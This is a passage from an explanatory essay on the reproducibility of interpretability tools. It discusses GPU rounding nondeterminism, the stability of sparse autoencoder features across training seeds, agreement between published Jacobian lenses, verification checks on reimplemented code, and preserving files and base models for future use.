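A seed doesn't fix this. It controls random choices, such as which prompts to use, and has no effect on rounding.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect on generated text. The experimenters used greedy decoding, which involves no random choice because the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy on the test problems varied substantially between combinations in bfloat16, moderately in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps), and hardly at all in the 32-bit format FP32.

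*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that tiny rounding errors usually leave the top token in place but can swap two tokens with almost equal scores, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. Fitting a lens doesn't involve generating text, so errors can't build up in this way, and their effect is probably much smaller than that of choosing different prompts. For example, the publisher of *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* merged two half-fits and found that the result matched the exact weighted average to within about 0.00003. A difference that small is harmless to someone using the lens, but it changes the checksum.

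Cooper and colleagues propose fixing the order of addition so that it depends only on the size of the problem and every GPU follows the same steps. They report that earlier solutions slowed models considerably and did not always give identical results across GPUs. For a small lens, using FP32 and stating a tolerance is more practical than guaranteeing identical bytes.

### Autoencoders trained from different seeds

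A more serious cause of variation between SAE runs is that training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries of features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its SAE training as robust to the random seed, based on tests with two seeds.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs feature by feature. Each has 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random seed.

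The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt activation. They counted a feature as shared only if both vectors led to the same match and both had a similarity of at least 0.7.

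By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose also report that when they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some features without a counterpart are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. Its match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a quite different description.

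If a card says that feature 12,314 in a particular sparse autoencoder (SAE) file responds to court citations, anyone with that file can check the claim. But one SAE isn't enough to conclude that the base model treats court citations as a basic unit, or that a retrained SAE would have such a feature. A card that names features should identify the file by its checksum, give the training seed, and say whether each named feature reappeared in a second training run.

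The seed can matter even when nobody retrains anything. DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Google's original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Features in two of those SAEs may look alike partly because of the shared seed.

### Which features come back

Later studies are less discouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in another run. The average was about 75%. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did.

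The unstable features activated less than half as often as the stable ones and responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in nearly the same region of the activation space, even though the individual features do not match. On this account, an unstable feature reflects something real in the model but is an arbitrary way of dividing it up.

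The 75% and 42% figures aren't comparable, because the base models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a strict measure like Paulo and Belrose's alongside looser ones, which is good practice for a model card too.

Training choices also change the share of stable features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the very small Pythia-70m. About 64% of features were stable when the SAE used 64 at a time, but only 3% were when it used 256. Many features in the second SAE had almost stopped activating, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

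Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on more data makes its features more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, rising to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score on a model card is no evidence that the features would reappear.

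Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE. They pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the result. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The drawback is having to train several SAEs to publish one.

For a hobbyist who can do only one training run, Lim and colleagues offer a way to predict which features are stable from six statistics of a single SAE. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single statistic was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A predictor trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance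 until they rescaled the statistics to suit that model. The largest model they tested had 410 million parameters, so anyone using the method on a 4-billion-parameter model should first check it against a second seed.

### How far public lenses agree

A Jacobian lens is an average with no random starting weights, so two fits that use the same formula should converge as the number of prompts grows. However, public lenses differ in both the prompts and the formula.

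| Lens | Prompts | Text | Target of the derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* | 25 | Sample of the Pile | Second-to-last layer |
| *The Jacobian lens*, for Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 | WikiText | Last layer, before the final normalisation |
| *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* | 250 | WikiText | Last layer |
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | 1,000 | FineWeb | Last layer |
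| *jspace-lenses* for Qwen2.5-7B on Hugging Face | 1,000 | "Diverse prompts" | Last layer |

The table leaves out some differences. The Olmo fit skips the first four tokens of each prompt, while senku21x's fit for Qwen3-8B skips 16. Kameshr's lens for Qwen2.5-7B estimates the matrices from 32 random projections instead of calculating every row. This saves time but adds random error, and the card gives no figure for it.

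The engineering analysis *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that, on GPT-2 medium, a lens's random error fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. By that rule, a 100-prompt lens has about three times the error of a 1,000-prompt lens for the same model, and a 25-prompt lens about six times. The error at layer 4 was also about four times that at layer 20, so a single figure for a whole lens doesn't show how much noisier the early layers are. More prompts may not fully solve this. *R-Lens*, which proposes another way to calculate the matrices, suggests that the Jacobian method itself may accumulate errors on the way back to the early layers.

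Those figures describe matrices. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the words that users read. They fitted lenses for Ministral-3-8B on separate sets of 100 texts, then used them to read the same activations from 80 prompts at four layers. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language, English or Chinese, disagreed about the top token for 1% to 10% of the prompts, while an English lens and a Chinese lens disagreed for 64% to 100%.

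Many of these disagreements were partly a matter of translation. In an example from another model, a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, the English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked the Chinese word for London first. He and colleagues broke each top token's score into contributions from features of the output matrix. Where the English and Chinese lenses for Ministral disagreed, the same feature contributed most to both scores about 60% of the time. This happened 44% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B, so many disagreements involved more than the choice of language. Using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 made little difference.

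This result affects what the fictional card can claim. The lens is fitted on English text, so a user who sees English words in its output for a French prompt can't conclude that the model works internally in English. The card should give both the number of prompts and their language.

Other studies measure agreement less directly:

- *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses for an image-and-text model on 1 to 1,000 prompts. With 100 prompts, the pattern of similarity between layers already closely resembled the pattern with 1,000.
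- *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) used a lens to calculate a score for each answer. Changing the fitting text left the ranking of the answers almost the same, with correlations of 0.964 to 0.990.
- *JLD* (2026) applied the method to images and compared the main directions each lens picked out. On a scale where 1 means identical, a 10-image lens scored 0.877 against a 100-image lens. Moving the target from the final output to the next layer lowered the score to 0.510.

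If language models behave like the image model, the choice of target layer may make two public lenses differ more than the number of prompts does. None of these studies measure how often the top words agree between lenses that different people published for the same model. That test would need only two downloads and a few hundred prompts.

The fictional hobbyist can at least test the lens against a second fit. Fitting a lens for a 9-billion-parameter model on 100 prompts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one GPU, so a second fit for the smaller model is practical. Suppose the hobbyist uses 100 new prompts from the same dataset, and the new lens finds the target in 304 of the 500 questions instead of 310. It succeeds on 88 questions where the logit lens fails, and fails on 54 where the logit lens succeeds. Its lead over the logit lens is 6.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of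 2.2 to 11.4. The second fit changes the matrices and some of the ranked lists but leads to the same conclusion.

### What checks on the code establish

Rewriting a method from its description can show whether the original result depended on one person's code. *JLence*, a project on GitHub, reimplements the Jacobian lens in this way and runs four checks on each of four models.

The first two checks have exact expected results. The readout code should return the model's own scores when applied to the final layer, and the lens should equal the logit lens when J_l is set to the identity matrix. In both cases, the largest difference from the expected result was zero.

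The third check uses a case that can be solved by hand. At the last layer no computation remains, so a change at one token affects only that token, by exactly the amount of the change. A text of S tokens has S(S + 1)/2 pairs of a token with itself or a later token, and S of those pair a token with itself. The average is therefore S divided by S(S + 1)/2, or 2/(S + 1), and the code gave this value.

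The Olmo lens has a value of exactly 1 at the same point, because its formula sums the effects on later tokens instead of averaging them. For texts of 64 tokens, the summed version would be 32.5 times the averaged one, ignoring any tokens that the code skips. The model's final normalisation removes this factor, so the word rankings would not change, but the numbers in the two matrices would not match.

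The fourth check compares the calculated derivatives with a direct measurement. The code nudges an activation slightly in both directions, runs the rest of the model each time, and divides the change in output by the size of the nudge. The two results differed by 0.5% to 2.1%. On the largest model, Gemma-2-9b, the error was 0.5% with a nudge of 0.1 but 33% with a nudge of 0.001. A smaller nudge can give a worse answer because subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error.

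These checks are good evidence that the code calculates the intended derivatives, but not that the words in the list reflect the model's reasoning, because the code would pass either way.

The developer counts five of six findings as reproduced, though one of the five is the set of code checks and another is described as anecdotal. The sixth finding was that removing the directions the lens reads damages multi-step reasoning while sparing more automatic abilities. On Gemma-2-9b, removing those directions lowered reasoning scores by 35.6% and automatic abilities by 17.4%, while removing random directions lowered them by 31.8% and 42.9%, respectively. The developer suggests that the effect appears only in much larger models and notes that the paper selected directions differently. Neither explanation has been tested here.

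Correct code can also lead to an unfavourable conclusion. Before reporting the failed GPT-2 replication described earlier, *J-Lens*'s author ran the identity check, which gave a difference of zero, and compared the derivatives with direct measurements. The engineering analysis also found that the logit lens did better in GPT-2 medium, and *JLence*'s developer found that it matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Three people with separate code reached similar conclusions about small models, which is stronger evidence than three identical files would be. But all three measured agreement with the model's next token, so they share that test's weakness.

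### When the files are gone

A record that is complete at release can be useless a few years later. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a small case in which experimenters tried ten models through a commercial service and one returned no successful answers. They suspected that their program had stopped waiting too soon, but they could not check because the service had since retired the model.

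*A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) tested whether published research code in the programming language R would run, using three versions of R and an automatic clean-up program. The code ran in 1,472 of 3,695 cases, or about 40%. The clean-up improved the rate by about 10%, and code from journals that review and verify it ran most often. Running without an error is a low standard, since the output may still differ from the published result. The study also predates interpretability lenses and covers another language, so the 40% figure is a reason for caution but does not estimate the rate for small releases.

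Different losses need different remedies. Trisovic, Durand and colleagues (2020) point out in *Advancing computational reproducibility in the Dataverse data repository platform* that data repositories preserve files for the long term but don't provide the software environment to run them. Tools that package code with its environment often lack long-term storage. A container is one such package, holding the code and the libraries it needs. The figures below are rough estimates of what each remedy would require for the fictional lens.

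| Remedy | Cost | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| List exact library versions | Minutes | An update that changes the result | A version may disappear |
| Publish the 100 prompts | Minutes, under 1 MB | A deleted or changed dataset | The dataset's licence may forbid it |
| Deposit the code in a data repository | About an hour | A moved or deleted code repository | The code may no longer run |
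| Build and store a container | Several hours, several GB | Missing or changed libraries | Another GPU may round differently |
| Keep a copy of the base model | About 8 GB | A deleted base model | The licence may forbid sharing it |

The first three are worth doing for almost any release. A container makes more sense when the code depends on many libraries or when other people plan to build on it. It needs its own long-term storage, and it won't help if the code downloads a base model that no longer exists.

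Losing the base model is the worst case because nobody could then use the lens, let alone refit it. The hobbyist can easily prepare for this by adding the SHA-256 checksums of the base model's weight files to the sidecar. If the original repository disappears, someone may still have a copy under another name. The copy's commit hash would probably differ, but matching checksums would confirm that its weights are the ones the lens was fitted on.
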